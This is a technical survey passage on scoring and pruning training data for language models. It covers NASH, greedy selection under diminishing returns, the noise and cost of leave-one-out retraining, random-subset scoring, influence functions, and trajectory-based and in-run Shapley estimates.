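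For any candidate set, NASH adds up the values of its texts for each evaluation example v to get a total t(v). It then looks for the set that maximises

the sum over v of −exp(−λ t(v))

where λ is a setting that the developer tunes. The curve flattens as t(v) grows, so extra support for an example that the set already covers well counts for less than support for a neglected one. Adding up the totals without the curve would give the ordinary Shapley ranking again.

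In the version of the three-organisation example where the first two cover the same topics, each of those two has values of ½ for A, ½ for B and 0 for C, while the third has 0, 0 and 1. Keeping the first two gives totals of 1, 1 and 0, and keeping the first and third gives ½, ½ and 1. Both sets of totals add up to 2, so ordinary Shapley values can't separate the pairs. With λ = 1, NASH gives the first and second a score of −1.74 and the first and third a score of −1.58, correctly ranking the first and third higher.

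With only one question, there is nothing to split, so NASH can't distinguish two documents that each teach the fact from two that are both needed to teach it. In both cases, each document has a value of ½.

The theory behind NASH assumes that if a training example ever helps the model with a particular evaluation example, it never hurts the model on that example. In a check on one dataset, the median training example violated this assumption in 0.025 percent of sampled cases, and the worst in 0.16 percent. These figures may make the assumption look more accurate than it is, because one point among 200 probably seldom changes a prediction, and cases with no change count as satisfying the assumption.

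Tian and colleagues tested NASH on logistic regression with 200 training points, and on two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned to classify short texts. The fine-tuning sets in the main tests had between 2,490 and 8,530 examples. In these tests NASH gave higher validation accuracy than random selection and ordinary Shapley ranking at every set size, with or without added label errors. Once the values were computed, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples took about 53 seconds, so nearly all the computing time goes into calculating the values. The tests measured accuracy on the same validation examples used to compute the scores, so the results may overstate the gain on new data. The tests also don't show that the method works for pretraining text.

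Removal scores did worse than Shapley values even when NASH combined them. Semivalues that put most of their weight on large sets also did poorly, whatever share of the data was selected. Tian and colleagues suggest that examples that add something to a large set may be of little use in a small one, and that one example's effect on a large set is so small that noise can hide it.

### Greedy selection and diminishing returns

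Greedy selection avoids fixed scores. It starts with no training text, trains with each candidate text added in turn, keeps the one that raises utility most, and repeats with the remaining texts. This is the adaptive method in reverse, and choosing ten texts out of a hundred takes the same 955 runs.

There is a guarantee for this procedure if utility has diminishing returns, a property mathematicians call submodularity. It means that adding a text to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. In symbols, if A is part of B and text i is in neither,

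U(A with i) − U(A) ≥ U(B with i) − U(B)

If adding text also never lowers utility, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the highest utility possible for a set of the same size. Mathematicians proved this in 1978.

A guarantee of 63 percent of the best possible loss reduction is weak for a language model. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. If the best subset of a given size would reduce the loss to 3.2, greedy selection could end at 6.0 and still satisfy the guarantee, though it may do far better in practice.

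Ranking texts by fixed scores can fail even when returns diminish. Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues prove this in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), using a corpus made of duplicates. Suppose a corpus has ten identical texts for each of eleven facts, and the developer can keep ten texts. One fact is worth 1 and the others are worth 0.99 each. A copy adds value only if it is added before the other nine, so its Shapley value is a tenth of the fact's worth, which is 0.1 for the first fact and 0.099 for the rest. Ranking by Shapley value therefore keeps all ten copies of the first fact, for a total worth of 1. Greedy selection keeps one copy of that fact and one copy each of nine others, for a total of 9.91. Every removal score in this corpus is zero, so ranking by removal selects texts at random, and Patel and colleagues prove that this can also do arbitrarily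 badly on other duplicated corpora.

Ranking texts by removal score is safer when they overlap little. Curvature, written κ, measures this overlap. It is defined so that 1 − κ is the smallest ratio, across all texts, of the gain from adding a text last to the gain from adding it first. If returns diminish and adding text never hurts, Patel and colleagues show that ranking by removal score reaches at least 1 − e^−(1−κ) of the best possible utility, which is 63 percent with no overlap and 39 percent at κ = 0.5. Chi and colleagues prove a different bound, (1 − κ)², which also covers Shapley values and gives 100 percent with no overlap. But a text's removal score is the gain from adding it last, so a single useful sentence with a perfect substitute in the corpus has a score of zero. This makes κ equal to 1, and both bounds are then zero. Any large corpus probably contains many such sentences.

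Chi and colleagues therefore replace the model's utility with a simpler function that has diminishing returns by construction. They link each training example to similar evaluation examples and greedily choose a set that covers as many of those as possible. The 63 percent guarantee applies to this coverage function, not to the trained model. On small datasets, the function predicted the utility of sampled subsets with a mean squared error of 0.019, compared with 0.089 for the best additive formula, which is direct evidence that the effects did not add up. In a larger test, they chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. The average score on three benchmarks was 63.9 percent, compared with 62.8 for random selection, each with a standard deviation of about 0.3 across three seeds. The gain is small but probably real.

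### Why trained models may break the assumptions

The greedy guarantee assumes that adding text never hurts, so it does not apply when a developer hopes to improve a model by deleting text. Some versions of greedy selection allow utility to fall as text is added, but their guarantee drops to 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the best achievable utility, and they still require diminishing returns.

Harmful data can also prevent diminishing returns. The NASH objective has diminishing returns when none of its Shapley values is negative, but real datasets also have negative ones. Tian and colleagues measured the departure with a ratio that is at least 1 when returns diminish. On one dataset the ratio was −6.28, and removing the fifth of the data with the lowest Shapley values raised it to 0.85.

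Learning can also produce increasing returns when none of the data is harmful. If a fact requires two documents, all of the improvement comes when the second is added. Patel and colleagues give the example of a simple learner that must label numbers between 0 and 1 as low or high, where the true boundary is 0.5. If it has seen only low examples, it labels everything low and is right half the time. Once it has seen both kinds, it puts the boundary midway between its highest low example and its lowest high one.

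Suppose the classifier has been trained only on the number 0. Adding a high example just above 0.5 moves the boundary to about 0.25 and raises accuracy from 50 to 75 percent. If the training set had also included a low example just below 0.5, accuracy would still have started at 50 percent, but adding the same high example would have raised it to nearly 100. The high example raises accuracy by about twice as much when added to the larger set, the reverse of diminishing returns.

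Greedy selection can fail completely when facts need several supporting examples. A method that keeps choosing examples for one fact may use up its budget before they improve utility, and it cannot determine in advance which facts need only a few. Patel and colleagues prove that, in such cases, no selection method can guarantee a fixed share of the best possible utility, even if it retrains after every choice. The proof uses artificial groups of examples, but similar cases may well arise in language models whenever a skill takes several texts to learn.

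Pruning usually starts from a large corpus, where these jumps may be rarer. In the boundary problem, the largest expected violation of diminishing returns is at most 4/m once the learner has m random examples. Patel and colleagues also measured violations in logistic regression and in a small image network, and found that they shrank as the training set grew. This is only mildly reassuring for pruning, because the effect of each example also shrinks as the training set grows, so the violations could remain large compared with the differences that decide which text to delete.

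They advise removing near-duplicates, making sure the data cover the task, and only then ranking by score, preferably scoring clusters or whole sources instead of single examples. Two sources are less likely than two sentences to be perfect substitutes, so the effect of removing both should be closer to the sum of their separate effects. However, removing a poor source also removes any useful sentences in it.

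## Retraining neural networks with one text removed: effect, noise and cost

Rules for ranking or greedily choosing texts need removal scores as input. Measuring these scores for a neural network requires training the model with and without each text. Speck and Shepard ran an unusually well-controlled experiment of this kind with a small GPT-2.

### One passage followed through training

Speck and Shepard trained 32 models, four for each of eight seeds. One of the four, called the twin, trained on the ordinary corpus. For each of the other three, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a row that held a different 194-token passage inside a fixed context. The first passage was about Jimmie Nicol, who drummed for the Beatles for eight shows in 1964 and whose full name occurs four times in the corpus. The second was about Gizmo Harrington, an invented session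 pianist, and the third was random keyboard characters. They chose the two prose passages so that each changed the batch's gradient by nearly the same amount.

Researchers tested whether a model had learned a prose passage by comparing it with a model trained on a different passage in the same surrounding context. Fifty steps after training on the Harrington passage, the model predicted it better than the other model did by 0.039 nats per token. The equivalent advantage for the Nicol passage was 0.044 nats. Both advantages appeared in all eight seeds, although each passage made up less than 0.1% of the tokens in a single batch.

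At the end of training, the differences were +0.010 nats for Harrington and −0.009 for Nicol, and neither was distinguishable from zero. With eight seeds, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a final difference of 0.025 nats for Harrington and 0.079 for Nicol. If the Harrington effect had stayed at 0.039 nats, the experiment would probably have detected it, so the effect seems to have faded. The evidence that the Nicol effect faded is weaker, because an effect of 0.044 nats could have lasted to the end undetected.

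These figures measure how well a model predicts the passage itself, whereas pruning depends on how well it predicts other text. On held-out web text, the models given the Harrington passage finished with a loss 0.00044 nats lower than the models given the Nicol passage (p = 0.31). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time, and the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.0013 nats or more. Because the experiment compared two inserted passages with each other, rather than models trained with and without a passage, it does not give a removal score for either.

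Comparing models with their twins also has problems. At the final step, one group of models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never seen, again with the same sign in all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift shared by all the models with a replaced row. A removal score also compares a changed run with an unchanged one, so it would include any such drift.

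Changing the row had a lasting effect on training, but the effect hardly depended on the row's text. Ten steps after the change, the loss on a training batch differed from the twin's by less than 0.0001 nats. The gap grew to roughly 0.01 nats after about a hundred steps and was still about 0.0015 nats at the end. Random characters and fluent prose produced much the same curve. The distance between the final weights and the twin's was 44 percent of the distance between the weights of two models with different seeds. Giving both runs the same seed therefore removes only part of the noise, because their later steps diverge once one row differs.

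The design has other limits. Speck and Shepard used one model size, one corpus, one pair of prose passages and one early step, and they replaced a row instead of deleting it. They also added the passage measurements after planning the main experiment. A text that appears near the end of training has fewer later steps to overwrite it, but the weight updates are smaller there and may leave a fainter trace. The experiment doesn't show which of these effects matters more.

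### How noise limits a removal score

Two runs on identical text finish with different losses if their seeds differ. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation across seeds of 0.0027 nats for a model with 50 million weights trained on 6 billion tokens. Nearly all of that variation came from training, so a larger evaluation set would not have reduced it much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a model with 300 million weights trained on only 200 million tokens. Varying the starting weights alone gave 0.0076, and varying the data order alone gave 0.0072. Each figure comes from only five runs, so the differences between them mean little, but fixing only one of the two sources leaves most of the noise.

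The lentil sentence in the first example scored +0.003 nats. Nobody could tell from one pair of runs this noisy whether the sentence helped.

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise slowly. If the losses of individual runs have a standard deviation of s, and the developer trains n models with the text and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

σ = s √(2/n), so n = 2s²/σ²

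Halving the error takes four times as many runs. With s = 0.0027, measuring the lentil sentence's score to within 0.001 takes about 15 runs with the sentence and 15 without. The developer can reuse the 15 runs on the full corpus to score every sentence, but needs 15 new runs for each sentence removed.

In a large corpus, removing a typical sentence probably changes the loss by far less than 0.003 nats. The average Shapley value gives a rough idea of the scale, because Shapley values add up to the utility of the whole corpus. A model with GPT-2's vocabulary starts at a loss of about 10.8 nats, and Speck and Shepard's models ended near 3.2, a drop of about 7.6 nats. Their corpus of 2.5 billion tokens holds about 125 million sentences at 20 tokens each, so the average Shapley value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ nats. The average removal score is probably smaller still, since a sentence adds less to a full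 corpus than to a small one.

Their held-out results directly measure the noise in a comparison between runs with the same seed. The difference between the Harrington and Nicol models had a standard deviation of 0.0011 nats across seeds. For one sentence, a developer would need about 350 million pairs of runs just to reduce the standard error to 6 × 10⁻⁸ nats, the size of the effect itself.

That figure is for an average sentence and a broad evaluation set. A sentence that states a rare fact could have a much larger effect on the model's answer to a question about that fact, and far fewer runs would detect it.

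### Comparing distributions of outcomes

A score from one run can mislead even when it is computed correctly. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and changed the order of just two training images. Gradient-based estimates of influence, which avoid retraining, scored one of the images high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

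They also point out that averaging over runs doesn't always show which text matters more. Suppose removing one text always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by a full point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest. The average effects are equal, but a developer who plans to train once will benefit more reliably from removing the first text, while one who can train many models and keep the best is better off removing the second.

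In their alternative, one person flips a coin to decide whether to delete a text, then trains the model. A second person sees only the resulting loss and guesses whether the text was there. The easier it is to guess correctly, the more influential the text. If the losses with and without the text form two bell curves of equal width, the score, μ, is the distance between their centres divided by that width, with a sign for the direction of the effect. An average effect of 0.001 nats against seed noise of 0.0027 gives a μ of 0.37, and the best possible guesser would be right about 57 percent of the time.

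Panda and colleagues prove that when training consists of many similar steps, the comparison approaches this bell-curve case, so a single number can be enough. Measuring μ directly would still take hundreds of runs with the text and hundreds without it. Their algorithm instead estimates μ from gradients collected during a single training run.

They tested the algorithm by adding 50 instructions slanted against Joe Biden to a set used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. The highest-scoring fifth of the data contained more than 60 percent of the slanted instructions, compared with 44 percent for LESS, a method that averages similarities between gradients. Across three training runs, the scores varied 64 percent less, relative to their size, than those from LESS. The test measured how well the scores found planted examples, not how the model changed after their removal, which even a stable score can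 predict wrongly. Because μ is measured in units of noise, a text with a tiny but very consistent effect can get a high score even though deleting it would hardly change the model.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, compare the whole distribution of outcomes with and without a text. They can measure the change in the average, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution must shift to match another. In a small regression problem, removing one point changed the average prediction most, but removing a different point changed the distribution most. Removing that second point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions much more variable from run to run. Among images of handwritten digits, they found examples whose removal made a model's output less variable while barely changing its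 average, and retraining confirmed this.

A text's effect on the variance between runs matters to a developer who can do only one large run. In *Through the Looking Glass*, three of eight seeds ended with much higher perplexities than the rest. A text that made such failures less likely might be worth keeping even if it didn't improve the typical run. But a single pair of runs isn't enough to estimate an effect on the variance, and estimating one usually takes more runs than estimating an effect on the average.

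Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend removal as a definition of influence: "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." Earlier researchers had found that gradient-based estimates poorly predict the result of retraining without one example. Part of the mismatch may come from the retraining, since a single retrained model is one draw from a wide distribution, so even a perfect estimate of the average wouldn't match it closely. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' evidence comes from small models, which they could retrain enough times to see the distributions. For a large language model, the definition may be sound but of little use for scoring sentences.

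### The cost of one run per sentence

Suppose there were no noise, and one run without each sentence were enough. Training a language model takes about 6 × P × T arithmetic operations, where P is the number of weights and T the number of tokens. For Speck and Shepard's model this is

6 × 124 million × 2.5 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

One such run for each of 125 million sentences would take about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. At the reported 9.8 hours per run, doing them one after another would take about 140,000 years.

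Scoring the corpus of a 124-million-weight model once would take nearly half as much computation as training Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any training run in its published figures. Newer models have probably used more, since the computation used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year.

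The cost rises quickly with scale. A corpus of T tokens has T/20 sentences, so the total is

(T/20) × 6PT = 0.3 P T²

If the model stays the same size, the total compute grows with the square of the corpus size, because a larger corpus makes each run longer and adds sentences to score. But developers usually train larger models on larger corpora, and if P grows in proportion to T, the total grows with the cube of T. A model with 12.4 billion weights trained on 250 billion tokens has a hundred times as many of each, so scoring its sentences would take a million times as much compute, or more than 400,000 times the figure for Grok 4.

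Removing texts in groups takes fewer training runs than removing them one at a time. With groups of k texts, there are k times fewer pieces to score. If the effects of the texts in a group add up, each group also has k times the effect of a single text. The measurement can then have k times the error, so each group needs k² times fewer runs, and the total number of runs falls by a factor of k³. If helpful and harmful texts are mixed at random in each group, their effects partly cancel and the reduction is closer to a factor of k².

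Experiments that remove groups of texts do find clear effects. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence estimates to pick out text that might help a model learn 15 grammatical patterns indirectly, then removed one group at a time and retrained with the same starting weights and data order. For every pattern and all five starting models, accuracy on the relevant grammar test fell further than it did after removing a matched random group. The effect on learning facts is less predictable. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that removing documents about a fact consistently made models less likely to learn it, but didn't always prevent them from learning it. These experiments can detect effects because the groups are large and the tests are narrow, but they don't give a score for any one sentence in a group.

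### Using every run to score every text

Removing one sentence at a time wastes most of the computation. Each run shows the effect of only the sentence left out, even though the model trains on 125 million others.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way around this for image classifiers. They trained each model on a random subset of the data. To score an example, they averaged the results of the models trained on it and subtracted the average for the rest. They could use the same models to score every example. The other training examples also varied between models, but independently of the one being scored, so their effects averaged out.

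The smallest version of this design splits the corpus randomly in half and trains one model on each half. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, points out that one such pair gives an unbiased estimate of a text's effect, one that would be right on average over many random splits. The estimate is also very noisy. If the measure is the loss on a single evaluation set, the pair yields only one difference, so every text in one half gets the same score and every text in the other half gets its negative. Distinguishing between texts in the same half requires more random splits.

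Feldman and Zhang worked out how many models are enough when the outcome is whether the classifier gets a particular image right. With t models, the expected squared error of each score is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1−p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

where p is the fraction of examples each model trains on or the fraction it leaves out, whichever is smaller. The first two terms are the noise in the two averages, and the last is negligible once t is large. With subsets of 70 percent, about 480 models bring the standard error below 0.1 for every example at once. Removing examples one at a time would take on the order of five million runs to reach that precision for 50,000 examples.

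They used more models than that: 2,000 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 4,000 for each of two smaller datasets. To check the scores, they split the models for one of the smaller datasets, CIFAR-100, into two batches of 2,000. They looked for pairs in which one training image raised the chance of classifying one test image correctly by at least 0.15. They found 1,095 such pairs with one batch and 1,062 with the other, and about 82 percent of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other list. They also found 35 pairs among handwritten digits, where earlier researchers had looked for such pairs by direct removal and failed.

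They then removed all the influential CIFAR-100 training images together. Average test accuracy across 100 runs fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. On the test images that the scores had identified, it fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. So the scores predicted the effect of a real deletion, at least for a group of examples with large effects.

Retraining only part of each network did not work as a shortcut. Feldman and Zhang tried training just the last layer on each subset, using features from a network already trained on all the data. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 training images met their threshold for memorisation, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The shared features already contained information from the examples left out of each subset.

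### What random subsets leave unsolved

A subset score measures what a text adds to a random part of the corpus, whereas a removal score measures what it adds to all the rest. If each model trains on a random 70 percent of the corpus and either of two documents is enough to teach a fact, each document is useful only when the other is missing, so it scores about 0.3. If the fact requires both documents, each scores about 0.7. With half-size subsets, each document scores ½ in both cases, which is also its Shapley value. Subset scores therefore reveal some value in redundant text that removal scores miss, but neither kind of score shows which combinations of texts are safe to delete.

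Small effects also still take many runs to measure with this method. It removes the need for separate runs for each text, but if half the models include a sentence and half don't, measuring its effect on the loss to precision σ takes 4s²/σ² runs. With s = 0.0027, measuring an effect of 6 × 10⁻⁸ nats to a precision equal to its size would take about eight billion runs. The real number would be higher, because models trained on different subsets vary more than models that differ only in seed.

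In *How many trained neural networks are needed for influence estimation*, Doubov, Cao and colleagues studied how influence estimation behaves as the number of models changes. They concluded that it requires many models, but that the exact number is hard to determine because it depends on training randomness and the difficulty of the test example.

Scoring a whole corpus makes errors more damaging. If none of the 125 million sentences had any effect, a developer who deleted those scoring at least two standard errors below zero would still remove about 2.8 million by chance. The lowest scores would also be far below zero, because the most extreme scores in a noisy list tend to have the largest errors.

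### Counterfactual memorization in language models

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained language models on random subsets of news articles, web pages and Wikipedia. For each of these three corpora, they took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 models of roughly 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the documents.

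The study was mainly about memorization. A document's score was the accuracy of models trained on it at predicting its tokens, minus the accuracy of models trained without it. Text that the other documents make easy to predict scores low, even if a model can reproduce it word for word. Among news articles with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39), because models trained without one copy had often trained on another.

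Zhang and colleagues divided their 400 models into separate groups and compared the rankings from each. Small groups produced different rankings, but the rankings were nearly identical once each group had 96 to 192 models. This is encouraging, but a document affects predictions of its own text much more than predictions of most other text.

They used the same models to measure how each training document affected predictions of each validation document. Most validation documents received almost no influence from any single training document. The exceptions were largely copies or reports of the same event, as in these examples from the news corpus:

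| Relation between training and validation document | Gain in share of tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The same article at two web addresses | 0.378 |
| Nearly the same agency report on two sites | 0.121 |
| Two versions of a report on one hockey game | 0.067 |
| Two reports of a turkey recall, one much fuller | 0.036 |

Below a gain of 0.02, the experiment showed no visible relation between the paired documents. It therefore detected the overlap that evaluation sets are supposed to exclude, but not the small, general benefits that pruning would have to rank.

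Memorization was a poor guide to usefulness. Documents with high influence on the validation set were usually strongly memorized, but many of the most strongly memorized documents had little influence on anything else. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of this text was low-quality, such as flattened tables, though some may have held rare facts that the validation set didn't cover. A developer couldn't tell the low-quality text from the rare facts using the influence scores alone.

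The training recipe also probably enlarged the effects. Each model trained on its documents for 60 passes, and validation accuracy began to fall after about five. Most large models train on each document far fewer times, so each document affects them less.

Researchers have since trained many comparison models at larger scales, mostly to study privacy. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment with OLMo 2, an open language model, in which a coin flip decided which document in each matched pair went into the training data. The experimenters could compare two runs at matching steps, including throughout the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

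Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained comparison models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. They tried to tell whether a text had been in a model's training corpus from how well the model predicted it. In practical settings, their method ranked a training text above an unseen one less than 70 percent of the time, while guessing would achieve 50 percent. A text should affect predictions of itself more than predictions of most other texts, so its effect on a separate evaluation set will usually be even harder to detect.

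## Estimating the effect of removal without retraining

Training each model on a random subset lets one run contribute to the score of every text, but measuring small effects this way still takes far too many runs. Other methods estimate removal scores without retraining, using a single trained model or a record of its training.

### From deletion to a slope

Deleting a text is an all-or-nothing change, but calculus works with gradual ones. Researchers therefore multiply each text's loss during training by a number, called here its data weight to distinguish it from the weights inside the model. A data weight of 1 means ordinary training, and at 0 the model learns nothing from predicting the text. Lowering the data weight of text i from 1 to 0 changes the evaluation loss from L(D) to L(D without i), and the difference is the removal score. The estimators calculate the slope of the evaluation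 loss at a data weight of 1, then extend it in a straight line to 0.

In a unigram model, the slope is the approximate score given earlier, (1/W) Σ [p(w)/q(w) − 1]. For the ten-word sentence with three useful words in a 1,000-word corpus, this formula gives +0.0020 nats, while exact subtraction gives +0.0033. In a corpus a hundred times as large with the same word frequencies, the two scores agree to within 1 percent, because the sentence is a much smaller part of the corpus.

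Unlike deleted text, text with a data weight of 0 stays in its training sequence, so the model still reads it as context for the words that follow. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that can set data weights for single tokens. A developer can use it to score one sentence inside a longer sequence without repacking the corpus, although the score leaves out whatever the sentence contributes as context.

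### Influence functions

Influence functions calculate the slope from the finished model alone. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017.

Write θ for the model's weights, N for the number of training texts, ℓ for the loss on text i and f for the loss on the evaluation set. Training lowers the average loss over the N texts. At the minimum, the average gradient is zero because the pulls of all the texts cancel out. Lowering the data weight of text i by a small amount ε takes away ε/N of its gradient, ∇ℓ, and upsets this balance. The weights then shift by some amount δ until the gradients cancel again. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each part of the average gradient changes as each weight changes, so the shift must satisfy

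H δ = (ε/N) ∇ℓ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of H gives the shift, and its dot product with ∇f, the gradient of the evaluation loss, gives the change in that loss. Setting ε to 1, for complete removal, gives the estimate

v(i) ≈ (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ

Suppose a model has one weight and 1,000 training texts, with ∇f = 0.5, ∇ℓ = 0.8 and H = 4. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 / (4 × 1,000) = +0.0001, so the text helps slightly. If H were 0.04, the loss surface would be flatter and the weight would move further after the removal. The estimate would then be +0.01. Some published versions leave out the factor 1/N, which doesn't affect the ranking, and some reverse the sign.

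The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, since otherwise the average gradient isn't zero. The loss must also curve upward in every direction, so that H has an inverse and the weights settle at a single point. The shift in the weights must be small enough that H and the gradients barely change. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neural networks usually break these conditions. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and their loss surfaces are often flat or curve downward in some directions.

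The usual fix, damping, adds a small number λ to the diagonal of H so that H has an inverse. This also changes what the formula estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, for neural networks it approximates the proximal Bregman response function, which is roughly how a trained model would change if someone altered one text's data weight and then adjusted the model, with a penalty for moving far from its current predictions and weights. The score therefore measures how the trained model responds to that change and does not directly predict the result of retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the first work to apply the method to language models with at least 810 million weights, also checked its estimates against this response function rather than against retrained models.

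Some theory supports using the formula anyway. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the slope through a sufficiently long training run, even if the loss has no single minimum. This may explain why the scores are at all informative for neural networks.

### Making the calculation affordable

Speck and Shepard's small GPT-2 has 124 million weights, so its Hessian would have 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and fill about 60 petabytes. Inverting it directly would take about a million times as much computation as training the model.

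Most methods replace H with a Gauss-Newton matrix, built from products of gradients. This matrix has no negative curvature, so damping always makes it invertible. Choe and colleagues show that with damping λ, a direction with curvature c keeps a share c/(c + λ) of its contribution to the score. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* sets λ to a tenth of each layer's average curvature. At that setting, a direction with average curvature keeps 91 percent of its contribution, and one with a hundredth of the average keeps 9 percent.

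The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so it needs further simplification. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately, ignoring curvature that links different layers. Even so, a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, and its part of the matrix has 5.6 trillion entries. For each token, the layer's gradient is the product of two much shorter lists, the layer's inputs and the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. K-FAC records how the numbers within each list vary together, using two tables with about 10 million entries in total. It assumes that the inputs are unrelated to the output gradients, so inverting the two tables separately gives an approximate inverse for the whole layer.

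EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass over the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from the correction and used plain K-FAC.

The formula also needs the gradient of every training text on the finished model, and computing these gradients takes about as much computation as one pass of training. For a model with 8 billion weights, one text's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes. Storing all of them is impractical, so EK-FAC recomputes them for each new batch of evaluation examples.

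Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, stores compressed gradients instead. The standard way to compress a gradient is to multiply it by a random matrix, but for a model with 8 billion weights the matrix would fill 128 terabytes. LoGra compresses each layer's inputs and output gradients before multiplying them together, so its matrices take up only about 1 gigabyte. In a test on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text, LoGra scored about 79,000 pairs of training and evaluation texts per second, compared with 12 for EK-FAC. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. In smaller tests against retraining, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC. *LoRIF* compresses the stored gradients further and applies the method to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples on a model with 70 billion weights.

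TrackStar also compresses gradients in this two-sided way, and estimates curvature from the compressed gradients of both the training texts and the evaluation examples. It then rescales every gradient to the same length, so a few texts with very large gradients can't dominate the ranking. The score measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction. A developer can rank texts by it, but it no longer estimates a change in nats.

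### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model, so two copies of a text get the same score no matter when each appeared in training. This makes the method poorly suited to large language models, which are often trained on each text only once and keep changing afterwards.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence. This is the change in the final loss if a text is removed from the batch in which it appeared, while the starting weights and every other batch stay the same.

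Suppose text i appears at step s of a run that ends at step T. Without the text, the model's weights miss a small movement, equal to the learning rate η times ∇ℓ. Each later step changes this difference. If H(t) is the curvature of the loss on the batch at step t, the step multiplies the difference by I − η(t)H(t), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers as it is. Multiplying through all the later steps gives

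v(i) ≈ η(s) ∇f · [I − η(T−1)H(T−1)] … [I − η(s+1)H(s+1)] ∇ℓ

The product shows how a text's effect can fade. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, 9,336 steps followed the altered batch. In a direction where η times the curvature is 0.001 at every step, less than 0.01 percent of the original difference remains after those steps. If the value is 0.0001, 39 percent remains. In directions where the loss curves downward, the difference grows.

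An early text's influence fades faster when later texts cover the same subject. In an example from Wang, Song and colleagues, an early text about quantum computing loses much of its influence if many more on the subject follow, because the model could learn the same things from them.

They compute the product backward from the last step, using compressed gradients and a Gauss-Newton approximation, and store a short list of numbers for each text. In a run of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, this method processed about 16 times as many texts per second as LoGra. They could check accuracy only on a small network that recognised handwritten digits. On that network, the estimates correlated strongly with the true effects of removing single examples, while influence functions correlated very weakly.

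In the Pythia run, after adjustment for the learning rate, texts from a brief opening phase had a large influence on the final model. Texts from the long middle phase had little, and influence then rose gradually toward the end. This kind of score therefore depends partly on where the random shuffle placed the text. If a developer prunes by these scores and then reshuffles the corpus, the scores reflect positions the texts no longer have.

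The product also describes plain gradient descent, but most developers train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale the step for each weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and compares both versions with true single removals. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

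| Model and training | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further training on WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further training on WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

These results are encouraging for a test against single removals, at least at low learning rates. The errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the model sees the text, because each step adds a small error from treating a curve as a straight line. Pretraining usually uses higher learning rates and many more steps, so the correlations there would probably be lower.

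### Shapley values during one run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids the long product by dividing the fall in evaluation loss at each training step among the texts in that step's batch. If the step is small, the fall is close to a sum with one term per text, η ∇f · ∇ℓ, where both gradients come from the model at that step. In a plain sum, a text's Shapley value is its own term, so there is no need to try different subsets. A text's score is the sum of its terms over the run, and all the scores together add up to approximately the total fall in loss. A more elaborate version also corrects for overlap between texts in the same batch.

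This takes almost no extra time, because the program can get the dot products from calculations that training already performs. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* reports that the method gave negative scores to about 16 percent of the Pile, an already filtered corpus. The original version assumes plain gradient descent, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that it does not directly apply to Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based.

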